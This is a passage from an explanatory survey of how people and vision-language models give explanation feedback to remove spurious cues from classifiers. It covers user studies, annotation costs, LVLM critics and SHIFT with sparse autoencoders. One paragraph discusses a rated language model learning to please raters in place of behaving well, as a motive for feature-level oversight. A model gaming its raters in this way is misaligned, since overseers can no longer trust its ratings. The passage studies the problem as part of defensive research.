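Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to explain images that contain the suspected cue, and to compute the map for the class that the cue indicates. But developers can only follow this advice if they already suspect a cue. The researchers also looked at a method that cuts images into segments and tests each one as a possible concept, without anyone naming the concepts in advance. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

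### Users with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues then gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

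| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who were not warned, those who saw explanations gave the faulty networks a median rating of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave them a 4. The explanations may have made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they did not reject the networks. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal networks a 3, so their caution did not help them tell the two apart. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty networks.

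However, a recommendation is an indirect measure of whether someone noticed a cue. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports pilot studies in which people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of the participants who gave a faulty network a 3 or a 4 may therefore have noticed the cue and decided it didn't matter. This would be just as bad for explanation feedback, because an annotator who sees a cue but accepts it gives no correction.

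Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people directly which attributes a model used. Their images show two kinds of abstract animal, built from blocks, that differ in the position of their legs. The researchers also subtly linked other attributes to the class. *Two4Two* (2021), which introduced the images, reports a first study with 30 people, who saw only example images and the model's predictions. Of these, 83% recognised that the model used leg position, but only 43% noticed that it used colour and 47% that it used the animal's rotation.

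In the main study, 240 people looked for two hidden cues, colour and the shape of the blocks. Some saw a plain grid of 50 images sorted by the model's output. Others saw either groups of images that illustrated automatically discovered concepts, or sequences in which an image gradually changed until the model's answer changed. The plain grid worked better than the concepts and about as well as the changing images, although the changing images helped people judge some attributes more accurately. An explanation is only worth producing if it helps people more than looking at the model's predictions would, and neither kind clearly did.

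### Searching for alternative rules

Instead of asking an expert to find the fault in one network, developers can train several networks that rely on different evidence and ask her to compare them. Ross and colleagues proposed this in 2017 for cases where nobody can supply masks. Their method, find-another-explanation, builds the masks from the networks' own input gradients:

1. Train a network on the labels alone.
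2. Compute its input gradients for every training example, and mask the features with the largest ones. The researchers often masked features whose gradient was at least 0.67 times the largest, typically 2% to 5% of them.
3. Train a new network with the explanation penalty on those masks.
4. Add the new network's most important features to the masks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

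An expert then examines the networks and chooses the one with the best reasons. She can begin with the examples on which they disagree.

On the five-by-five-pixel images, the first network used the corner rule and the second used the top-row rule. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, as expected when there are only two rules to find. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later networks relied on them less. They were less accurate on the training data but more accurate on test records without those measurements. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal test accuracy, though by the last repetition the network had started to use the grey squares again in some cases.

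The method can therefore produce a good network without anyone naming the cue, but someone still has to recognise which network is good. On Iris-Cancer, choosing by training accuracy would have favoured the wrong network. The masks also cover whatever the earlier networks used, including valid evidence. If the first network relies on both the tag and the lungs, the second has to avoid both. This matters less when the data contain several good ways to reach the answer. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the important words changed from one network to the next and training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

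*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents a much faster way to choose among models with similar accuracy. It applies to networks that classify an image by comparing it with prototypes, which are image patches from the training data. Someone looks through the prototypes and removes a bad one, and within seconds the system finds new weights that don't use it, with little loss of accuracy. If no such weights exist, the system reports this. In a test on skin lesions, the researchers identified ten of 21 prototypes as irrelevant or redundant. Removing nine of them raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. When they removed the tenth despite the system's warning, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

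### Dark corners in skin photographs

Friedrich and colleagues noticed the dark corners in skin photographs by accident, in Grad-CAM maps of a network they had trained with the 2017 penalty to ignore coloured patches. The corners come from the dermoscope, the magnifying instrument doctors use to examine skin. The researchers saw the discovery as a benefit of working with explanations, since people can learn about their data while correcting a model.

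It is unclear whether the network had used the corners all along or switched to them only when it lost the patches. Heat maps usually show importance relative to the strongest region, so if the network had used both, the patches could have made the corners look faint. Either way, an annotator who stopped after the first correction would have missed the corners.

There is good reason to treat dark corners in skin images as a cue. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that they were much more common in melanoma images than in benign ones in a widely used collection, and that a network trained on it tended to predict melanoma when they were present. This tendency probably depends on the data, though. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes a network that learned to ignore dark corners when the training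 set included them.

Yan and colleagues also developed a systematic way to find such cues. They computed Grad-CAM maps for a random sample of the training images and clustered similar ones, using both the maps and the images. A person then looked at each group and named what its members had in common. This showed that networks responded to rulers, dense hair and air pockets as well as dark corners. A pattern that someone might dismiss in one map is easier to notice in a whole group, and the search doesn't depend on a few chosen examples. The person can then mark a whole concept as irrelevant, and the 2017 penalty applies to that concept instead of to pixels. But grouping only helps if the cue produces distinct groups, and in Delzer and Bender's tests it didn't always do so.

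Software can sometimes name such cues too. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested an automatic method on sound classifiers with five planted cues, four of which the classifiers had learned to use. The method clearly named three of the four. It described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms about classifiers that had not learned a cue. This is better than the unwarned participants did in 2022, but the data were of a different kind and the researchers had planted the cues.

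### Feedback from real people

When real people give the feedback, the order in which they see examples might affect their judgement. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025). Participants saw heavily blurred photographs that each contained one face, with a box that supposedly showed what a classifier had relied on. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could decide when the box was wrong.

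In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs, and the box was correct in 60% of them. For one group this rate rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the third it stayed at 60%. On average, participants' boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face in every group. But early mistakes made people slightly more sceptical. When a photograph was hard and the box was wrong, participants' final boxes overlapped with it by 19% in the group that saw most of the mistakes in the first half, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

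In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. In the first session, the model's boxes were correct 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. In it, participants' boxes covered 78% of the face in all three groups, and the order had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for explanatory interactive learning.

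Image difficulty mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in hard ones. When the box was already correct, their final box overlapped with it by 92% in easy photographs but only 67% in hard ones, so people sometimes replaced a correct explanation with a wrong one. Because everyone knew that the right answer was the face, the study shows that people can correct explanations fairly well when they know what to look for, but not whether they would notice an unfamiliar cue.

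Some people struggle even with clear instructions. In a study in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, online participants had to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured square. The researchers had added these squares to photographs of birds, and 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes clearly depended on them. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20 because they had found two or fewer of the 27 or had removed more than two prototypes from images without a square. Only four earned the bonus for finding all 27 within 30 minutes. Some of the others may have been careless, as real annotators can be.

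People may find it easier to recognise a cue when the explanation names it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, worked with models that score a set of concepts and predict the class from those scores. One model's concepts were words, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", and the other's were image patches. Six people selected the concepts that seemed spurious. Someone who sees "beach" listed as a reason for classifying a bird as a waterbird can question it without studying a saliency map, but the list can't alert them to a cue it leaves out.

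The researchers then tried several ways of using this feedback. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent, averaged over the six people.

| What happened to the model | Image patches | Words |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.9 | 25.8 |
| Selected concepts removed | 74.4 | 13.9 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Removed, then retraining on adjusted data | 79.4 | 51.9 |

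Removing the concepts was not enough, and it worsened the results in the model with words, probably because the model had too little else to use. Ordinary retraining brought in new background concepts, such as "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. The last method gives more weight to training images in which the rejected concepts do not match the usual class, and mixes pictures of those concepts into the other images. Its gains were large but uneven, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for the best result in the model with words. Still, six people improved a model by judging its reasons, without anyone drawing masks.

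*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) gave a similar kind of model to 12 people with experience diagnosing skin diseases. Seven of them changed its concept scores, 93 times in total. The study found that 65.4% of interventions were on an inaccurate model and the rest on an accurate one, which suggests that people objected more often when there was more to correct. But only 12 interventions changed the model's prediction. An expert can correctly reject a stated reason that has little effect on the answer.

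### Trust in plausible explanations

People tend to believe what explanations suggest about a model, as Teso and Kersting's students did. This is useful if the explanations are representative, but it can mislead people who see only examples on which a faulty model behaves well.

Earlier work gives some support to this worry. Pesenti and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, which found that people who first saw a system behave correctly later relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves. People who first saw errors underestimated the system. Popordanoska and colleagues argued in 2020 that a system that chooses its own examples can lead people to trust it too much by showing mostly easy ones, and suggested letting people choose the examples instead. That would also let an annotator look for images with a cue she suspects.

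Honeycutt and colleagues found in 2020 that people who corrected a model trusted it less and thought it less accurate. Pesenti and colleagues found no difference in trust between groups that saw the same mistakes in different orders. In their first experiment, all three groups' average trust ratings were between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which 1,150 online participants predicted the decisions of image classifiers, including one trained on biased photographs of huskies and wolves. Participants who had seen uninformative explanations made worse predictions than those who had seen none.

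*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes interviews in which people read more into explanations than they contained, particularly when an explanation listed the features that mattered in a single case. An annotator who makes this mistake could see a clean map for one X-ray that has no tag and conclude that the network never uses the tag. In the interviews, giving people a more suitable explanation did not reliably change how they understood the first one.

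## What the feedback costs and who can give it

An annotator who notices a cue still has to mark it, often on many images, and someone has to pay for her time. A rough formula for the total is:

```
cost = cues in the task × judgements per cue × price of one judgement
```

Researchers usually test explanation feedback in settings that require little human work or expertise. They plant a single cue, let a computer draw the masks and choose pictures that anyone could judge. In the benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues, for example, a few dozen masks were enough to overcome the grey squares. A hospital's X-rays, by contrast, may contain many cues, some of which may be recognisable only to a radiologist.

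### Boxes instead of outlines

Outlining an object pixel by pixel is the most laborious way to make a mask. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether rough boxes around the object would do instead. They trained networks on everyday photographs, with a reward for keeping positive attribution inside the box. With boxes on 25 photographs, 1% of one training set, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the photographs gave results close to those from boxes on all of them.

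The boxes didn't have to be accurate either. Making them up to 50% larger had almost no effect on this method, but it worsened results with an older loss that pushes the network to spread its attribution evenly over the box, including any background inside it.

Oversized masks did the most damage in the tests by Ghitu and colleagues, but those masks marked what the model should ignore. An oversized box around the object only lets the model use some extra background.

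A model's explanation maps can improve without the model itself improving, so Rao and colleagues also trained networks on images in which the background always matched the bird's class. Boxes on 1% of the training images raised accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. The networks' behaviour did change, but they still got almost half of these images wrong.

A box around the bird rules out every background cue, so the annotator doesn't have to know what the cues are. But the box can't rule out a cue that also covers the object, such as the colour tint in the tests by Dembinsky and colleagues.

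### One judgement for many images

An annotator can also judge a feature once for a whole class instead of marking images one at a time. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, did this for 232 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with about 1,300 training images per class. They started from a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, which tends to make its internal features easier for people to interpret. The method has four steps:

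1. For each class, select the five features in the network's last hidden layer that contribute most to the class score. A feature's contribution is its average activity on images of the class, multiplied by its weight in the score.
2. Show five crowd workers the five images that activate the feature most. Add heat maps, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate whatever the feature responds to.
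3. Ask each worker whether the feature responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most choose a separate object or the background, the feature counts as spurious for that class.
4. Take the 65 images of the class that activate the feature most, and use the feature's heat map on each one as a mask.

The workers judged 1,160 class-feature pairs and found 160 spurious. The fourth step turned these judgements into masks on 52,521 images. To check the masks, Singla and Feizi showed workers the strongest and weakest examples for each spurious feature. For 95% of the features, most workers agreed that both sets of heat maps highlighted the same thing.

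Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the study to the other 768 classes and reported what they paid. That makes it possible to work out a price per cue, before any fees charged by the crowdsourcing platform:

```
137 workers × 140.15 tasks each    ≈ 19,200 tasks (five for each of 3,840 pairs)
19,200 tasks × $0.10               = $1,920
$1,920 / 3,840 pairs               = $0.50 per pair
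$1,920 / 468 spurious pairs        ≈ $4.10 per cue found
```

The reported average pay of $8 an hour implies that each task took about 45 seconds and the whole study about 240 hours. A $0.50 judgement spread over 65 images costs less than a cent per mask, not including the cost of checking the masks. Only 12% of the pairs were spurious, so most of the money went to confirming that features were not spurious. If only 1% had been spurious, finding each spurious cue would have cost about $50.

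The judgements can be used for more than one model. Wang and colleagues tested 89 models and found that all did worse on images with weak spurious cues and largely struggled with the same classes. Retraining only a model's last layer on such images reduced the problem with little loss of accuracy.

The price was low partly because each worker had little to decide. In one case, a feature for the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat, seemed to respond to the mountains behind the animal. Two workers thought it responded to the ibex and three disagreed, so it was labelled spurious. The method also misses cues that a heat map can't show, such as a person's gender. Five features per class may be too few, because Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher.

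### Correcting one cue can strengthen another

The number of cues in a task is hard to estimate in advance, even for data that thousands of researchers have used. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carried a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images reduced a common network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because the network mistook many other objects for cartons.

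They also showed that correcting one cue can make a model rely more on another. Their UrbanCars dataset contains pictures of city cars and country cars. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows the effect of Group DRO when the researchers gave it labels for the background, the second object or both. The last three columns give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on images where the cue points to the wrong type of car.

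| Cues labelled | Accuracy on the usual mix (%) | Drop: background misleads | Drop: object misleads | Drop: both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Labelling only the background more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by the object, and labelling only the object doubled the drop caused by the background. The worst result came from a method that discards training images until the groups are equal in size, which made the drop caused by the unlabelled background 3.9 times as large as with ordinary training. These methods use group labels instead of explanations, but an annotator who masks only the cue she has noticed could cause the same problem.

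*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple linear model. Each cue adds a fixed amount to the score of the correct answer when it points the right way and subtracts the same amount when it misleads. The model is right when the total is above zero. Training on copies with a cue randomised removes that cue from the total. Suppose the valid evidence is worth 2, the background 4 and a watermark 3.

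| What misleads | No correction | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Background | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Both | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |

After the background is corrected, the model misclassifies images with a misleading watermark, because the background no longer outweighs the watermark. But the lowest total rises from −5 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, correcting another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it harms particular groups. The UrbanCars results fit this, since labelling either cue reduced the accuracy drop on images where both cues were misleading.

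The model also implies that developers only have to find and correct enough cues for the valid evidence to outweigh the remaining ones combined, so they should start with the strongest.

Deep networks behaved similarly in Alavi's tests. On bird photographs with a background cue and a watermark, correcting the background cue raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The loss from correcting only some cues was much larger on pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted cues, where correcting four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images in which only the other cues were misleading.

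Having many cues also makes each one harder to find. When Alavi altered one of the eight, the network's answer rarely changed, because the other seven outweighed it. A search based on changed answers found no cues in three of five runs, but one based on changes in the score found all eight.

Li and colleagues avoided the trade-off by training a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and combining the layers' answers. On UrbanCars, this cut the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But the method only works for cues developers already know about.

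### When the data change

Feedback takes more work when data arrive over months or years, because an old correction may no longer fit. A problem that needs correcting can also go unnoticed, because a model that relies on a spurious cue may keep the same error rate as long as the cue works, even if the real relationship between the input and the answer has changed.

Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, tested a system that asks a person for help only when a few features dominate an explanation, which they treat as a symptom of a spurious cue. If the person rejects a feature, the system randomises it in the training data. The system asked for feedback at most 106 times on a stream of 40,000 simple examples with a planted cue, and at most five times on 45,312 records of electricity prices. It also detected more of the real changes in the data than a version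 without feedback. Asking so rarely keeps the person's workload low, but the system might never ask about a cue whose influence is spread over many features. The cue stayed fixed in the experiments, and Lalletti and Teso note that earlier feedback may become obsolete if the cue changes.

### A model in the annotator's place

Wang and colleagues suggested two ways to do without the crowd workers. Software could outline the object and reject any feature whose heat map falls mostly outside it. Or a person could list possible cues in words, and a vision-language model, which relates text to images, could sort the photographs by how strongly each cue appears. Any cue that doesn't affect accuracy could then be dropped.

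A more complete system comes from Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, a paper presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. People write a short description of how to recognise each class, and the system uses it to produce a mask for each image:

1. It selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident.
2. It computes an attribution map for each image and divides the image into regions, seven in the medical tests, according to where the positive attribution is concentrated.
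3. A vision-language model, called the critic, receives the image, the regions, the correct label and the description of the class. It writes an assessment of whether each region is relevant.
4. A second model, the judge, turns the assessment into a yes or no for each region. People guide it with a few sample assessments and the verdicts they would give.
5. The rejected regions become the mask in the 2017 loss, and the classifier is trained further.

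Selecting images the classifier was confident about saved a lot of effort. On knee X-rays with a planted hospital tag, 56% of the selected images contained the tag, compared with 25% of a random sample and 2% of the images the classifier was least certain about. This supports the earlier concern that searching for uncertain cases can miss the cue.

The researchers used GPT-4o as both critic and judge in their main experiments, then compared it with two other models on the knee X-rays. The prices are from November 2025.

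| Critic and judge | Price per million input tokens | Correct rejections | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.15 | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | 100% | 20 points |

GPT-5, the better model, was also cheaper than GPT-4o. Even at 10,000 input tokens per image, the 256 images used for the correction would cost $3.20 with GPT-5, plus the cost of its output. The gains varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points for GPT-5, so its advantage over GPT-4o is uncertain. "Correct rejections" is only the share of rejected regions that contained part of the tag, so a critic could score 100% and still miss the tag in many images.

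With GPT-4o, the system raised worst-group accuracy on both knee X-rays and skin photographs without lowering overall accuracy. On the knee X-rays, discarding images to equalise the groups raised worst-group accuracy even more, but it greatly lowered overall accuracy and needed a label for the tag on every image.

Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with data science backgrounds to review the system's work. The reviewers agreed with its choice of regions in 88% of cases and with the critic's reasoning in 87%. In 86% of cases, they thought the classifier's explanations matched their expectations better after the correction. The last figure concerns only the maps, so it is weak evidence that the classifier itself improved.

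*A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to score heat maps from 0 to 5. The model's scores matched human ratings better than three standard measures did. But agreement with people has the same weakness here, because neither the model's scores nor the human ratings test whether a map is faithful.

### What people still have to check

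With a system like this, people decide what counts as a good reason, and a model applies their decision to each image. This saves time but also spreads mistakes. If a description of a skin cancer leaves out a sign in the surrounding skin, the critic may reject that skin as a reason in every photograph. People will miss the error unless they check the masks.

Alavi measured the damage an unreliable automatic checker can do when a system changes the data instead of penalising explanations. The checker is supposed to approve only altered images that still match their label. In the bird experiment, some approved images had a bird of the other class pasted in but kept their original label. When only the background was corrected, a 5% rate of such errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

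The linear model gives a limit on the error rate, above which the model fails on at least one group:

```
limit = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)
```

Here p is the probability that the valid evidence points to the correct answer, R is the total strength of the cues that remain uncorrected, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). If the valid evidence has strength 2, p is about 0.88. The limit is then about 20% with one remaining cue of strength 1, and 50% with none. The limit is lower when one class is rare. After adjusting for this, Alavi calculated limits for the birds of 3% with only the background corrected and 21% with both cues corrected, which roughly matched the error rates at which performance collapsed. The original predictions of 10% and 50% were too optimistic.

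These errors are plausible. In another of the tests, a system learned to hide cues by painting over the object itself, and CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, approved 79% to 92% of the results.

The remedy is to check a random sample of each kind of change. In the bird experiment, checking 50 images was enough to expose the pasted birds, and without the check worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. If a person checks 50 images and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 3%, she would have to check 99 images and find no mistakes. The number she has to check doesn't depend on how many images the system alters, so the work of this kind of oversight grows with the number of corrections and not with the size of the dataset.

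Checking can also remove a useful correction. Alavi used a system that proposes cues based on a classifier's mistakes, generates altered images and checks them with other models. The method beat ordinary training on five of six datasets. On the sixth, where gender was the cue for blond hair, the check in one run discarded the change that targeted gender and kept a change to beards. On the other datasets, the main weakness was the image editor, which often left the cue unchanged. On a standard bird dataset, worst-group accuracy was 74.1% with ordinary training, 80.0% with generated changes and 93.5% with exact changes.

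### Judgements that need an expert

Crowd workers could judge ImageNet features for $0.10 because most people can tell an otter from the water around it, and the researchers gave them definitions and sample pictures for less familiar classes. A specialist's time costs far more. If a doctor earned $100 an hour and also took 45 seconds per judgement, one opinion on each of 3,840 pairs would cost $4,800, and five opinions would cost $24,000. Drawing a box on every image would usually cost much more than that.

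Vision-language models reduce the work of giving feedback mainly for cues that don't require medical knowledge. On the knee X-rays, GPT-4o rejected the hospital tag but could not judge which parts of the knee mattered, and the researchers did not ask it to. On the skin photographs, it could reject everything outside the lesion, including shadows and reflections that nobody had mentioned. Neither task tested whether it could recognise a wrong reason inside the knee or the lesion. The people who reviewed GPT-4o's work were familiar with medical images, but Koebler and colleagues recruited them for their data science background, not as doctors.

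Experts may also find it hard to write the descriptions such a system needs, because they have learned to recognise many patterns without putting them into words. Some wrong reasons can't be seen in the image. Anyone can be taught to reject a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, but a person had to know how hospitals treated patients with asthma to question the asthma rule in the pneumonia records.

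## Feedback on a model's internal features

A mask can't separate an object's colour from the object itself. For a cue like colour, rejecting the concept would be more useful than rejecting the pixels, but this is only possible if the explanation shows which concepts the model used.

### Rejecting a colour

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) gives the example of a network meant to recognise scenes containing a large cube and a large cylinder. Every large cube in the training pictures is grey, so the network learns to look for large grey cubes. A heat map highlights the cube, which is the right object, but doesn't show whether its shape or its colour mattered. The same problem occurred with handwritten digits whose colours matched their labels during training. A network got all the training images right but only 23% of the test images, where the colours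 no longer matched. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero.

Their solution was to split the classifier into two parts. The first part turns the picture into a table with a row for each object and entries for properties such as shape, size, material and colour. The second predicts the class from the table. An explanation can then assign importance to table entries as well as to pixels, and a person can mask either:

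```
explanation loss = λ · (penalty on masked pixels)
                 + (1 − λ) · (penalty on masked table entries)
```

Each penalty can take the form of the 2017 loss. A rule about the table can apply to one picture, one class or the whole dataset, so someone who decides that colour should never count only has to say so once. Stammer and colleagues report that this feedback corrected networks that relied on cues a heat map could not identify.

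However, someone has to choose the properties in advance, and nobody can reject a cue that the table leaves out.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders provide a list of possible concepts without anyone choosing them beforehand. At any point inside a language model, the activity is a long list of numbers. The individual numbers, or neurons, rarely have a clear meaning, probably because the model represents many more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

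```
x = b + f₁·v₁ + f₂·v₂ + ... + remainder
```

Here x is the model's activity, b is a constant, each v is a direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. Training makes the remainder small and penalises the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. After training, people work out what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

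Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to correct a text classifier. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with the largest effects. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so the researchers multiply each feature's strength by the slope of the loss, averaged over ten points between zero and the actual strength.
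2. Have a person judge whether each of these features is relevant to the task. She looks at the passages that activate it most strongly and at the words whose predicted probabilities change most without it.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features by setting their strengths to zero for every input.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still off.

As a simplified example of the third step, suppose a classifier labels a biography "nurse" if its score is positive and "professor" if it is negative.

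| Contribution to the score | Female nurse | Male nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Gender features | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Nursing features | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Remainder | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +4.5 | −2.5 |
| Total with gender features off | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Switching off the gender features stops the classifier from mistaking the male nurse for a professor. But the remainder, the part of the model's activity that the autoencoder's features don't capture, also contains some information about gender, and nobody can inspect it feature by feature. If the remainder contributed −1.5 for the male nurse, the corrected total would be −0.5 and the classifier would still mistake him for a professor. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, the remainder accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the model's activity.

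### Sixty-seven features

The researchers tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted every label. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was linear and read the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters.

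The first step left 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The table shows the results on the balanced test set as percentages. The gender column is the share of outputs that match the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier's answers no longer depend on gender overall.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
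|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased biographies | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features off, chosen using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 features off, chosen by people (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them automatically with the balanced labels. The researchers could not try SHIFT with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. Retraining also helped, although it used the same biased biographies. In Enouen and Galhotra's study, ordinary retraining had introduced new spurious concepts.

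The researchers later repeated the test with Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and rejected 43 of 46 features. Switching these off raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%, and retraining then raised it to 92.9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect on either model, so the choice of features mattered by the standard of the random-marks experiments.

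This approach is attractive for human oversight mainly because it did not require labelled examples in which the cue and the label disagree, which Group DRO and similar methods need. Each judgement also applied to every biography the classifier would process. The judges did need a large general collection of text that included male nurses to interpret the features, but such text needs no labels and is usually easy to find.

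Marks and colleagues also had a harder problem in mind. When people train a language model by rating its answers, good behaviour and behaviour that merely pleases the raters may earn the same ratings on every example the raters can check, so no relabelling would separate the two. But if the model represents them with different features, a person might be able to reject the wrong feature. In a 2025 conference talk about the work, Marks and colleagues described the aim as getting "right answers for the right reasons".

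### An easy cue to remove

The biography test provides little evidence about whether people would notice an unfamiliar cue, because the researchers who judged the features had also built the dataset around gender. Someone who read the list of 67 features without knowing this might still question several that concern women, but the experiment did not test that.

Gender is also unusually easy to remove from these biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum reply to *Sparse Feature Circuits*, reports that ten of the 55 rejected features came from the point where words enter the model, before any layer has processed them. Switching off only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the results with all 55 switched off. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

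Features may not have been necessary, because anyone who can name gender as the cue can make this correction with a list of words. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies, then training a classifier on the model's first layer, gave 93.7% and 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With the layer used in the original test, profession accuracy was only 86.5%.

This is the closest these experiments come to comparing feedback on concepts with feedback on inputs, and feedback on concepts shows no clear advantage. It should be more useful when a cue has no fixed vocabulary. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* attributes that reliance to the dataset, not the method, and recommends harder tests, such as separating correct answers from flattering ones in a model that scores answers for training. Its authors knew of no attempt to separate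 concepts of this kind.

### Cues that the features miss

An autoencoder may have no feature for the cue. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes earlier work on a very large autoencoder that had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. If a concept appears once in a billion words or word fragments, an autoencoder might need a billion features to represent it reliably. A cue found in only one hospital's records could easily be that rare.

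To test how missing features would affect SHIFT, Muhamed and colleagues kept only 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each autoencoder. Worst-group accuracy on the biographies was then 48.6%, and retraining raised it only to 57.1%. They also trained the full autoencoders further on text resembling the biographies, which they found by searching a general collection with five biographies as examples. Worst-group accuracy was then 88.5% before retraining, compared with 76.0% for the general autoencoders. But they used balanced labels to choose which features to switch off, and SHIFT is meant to work without such labels.

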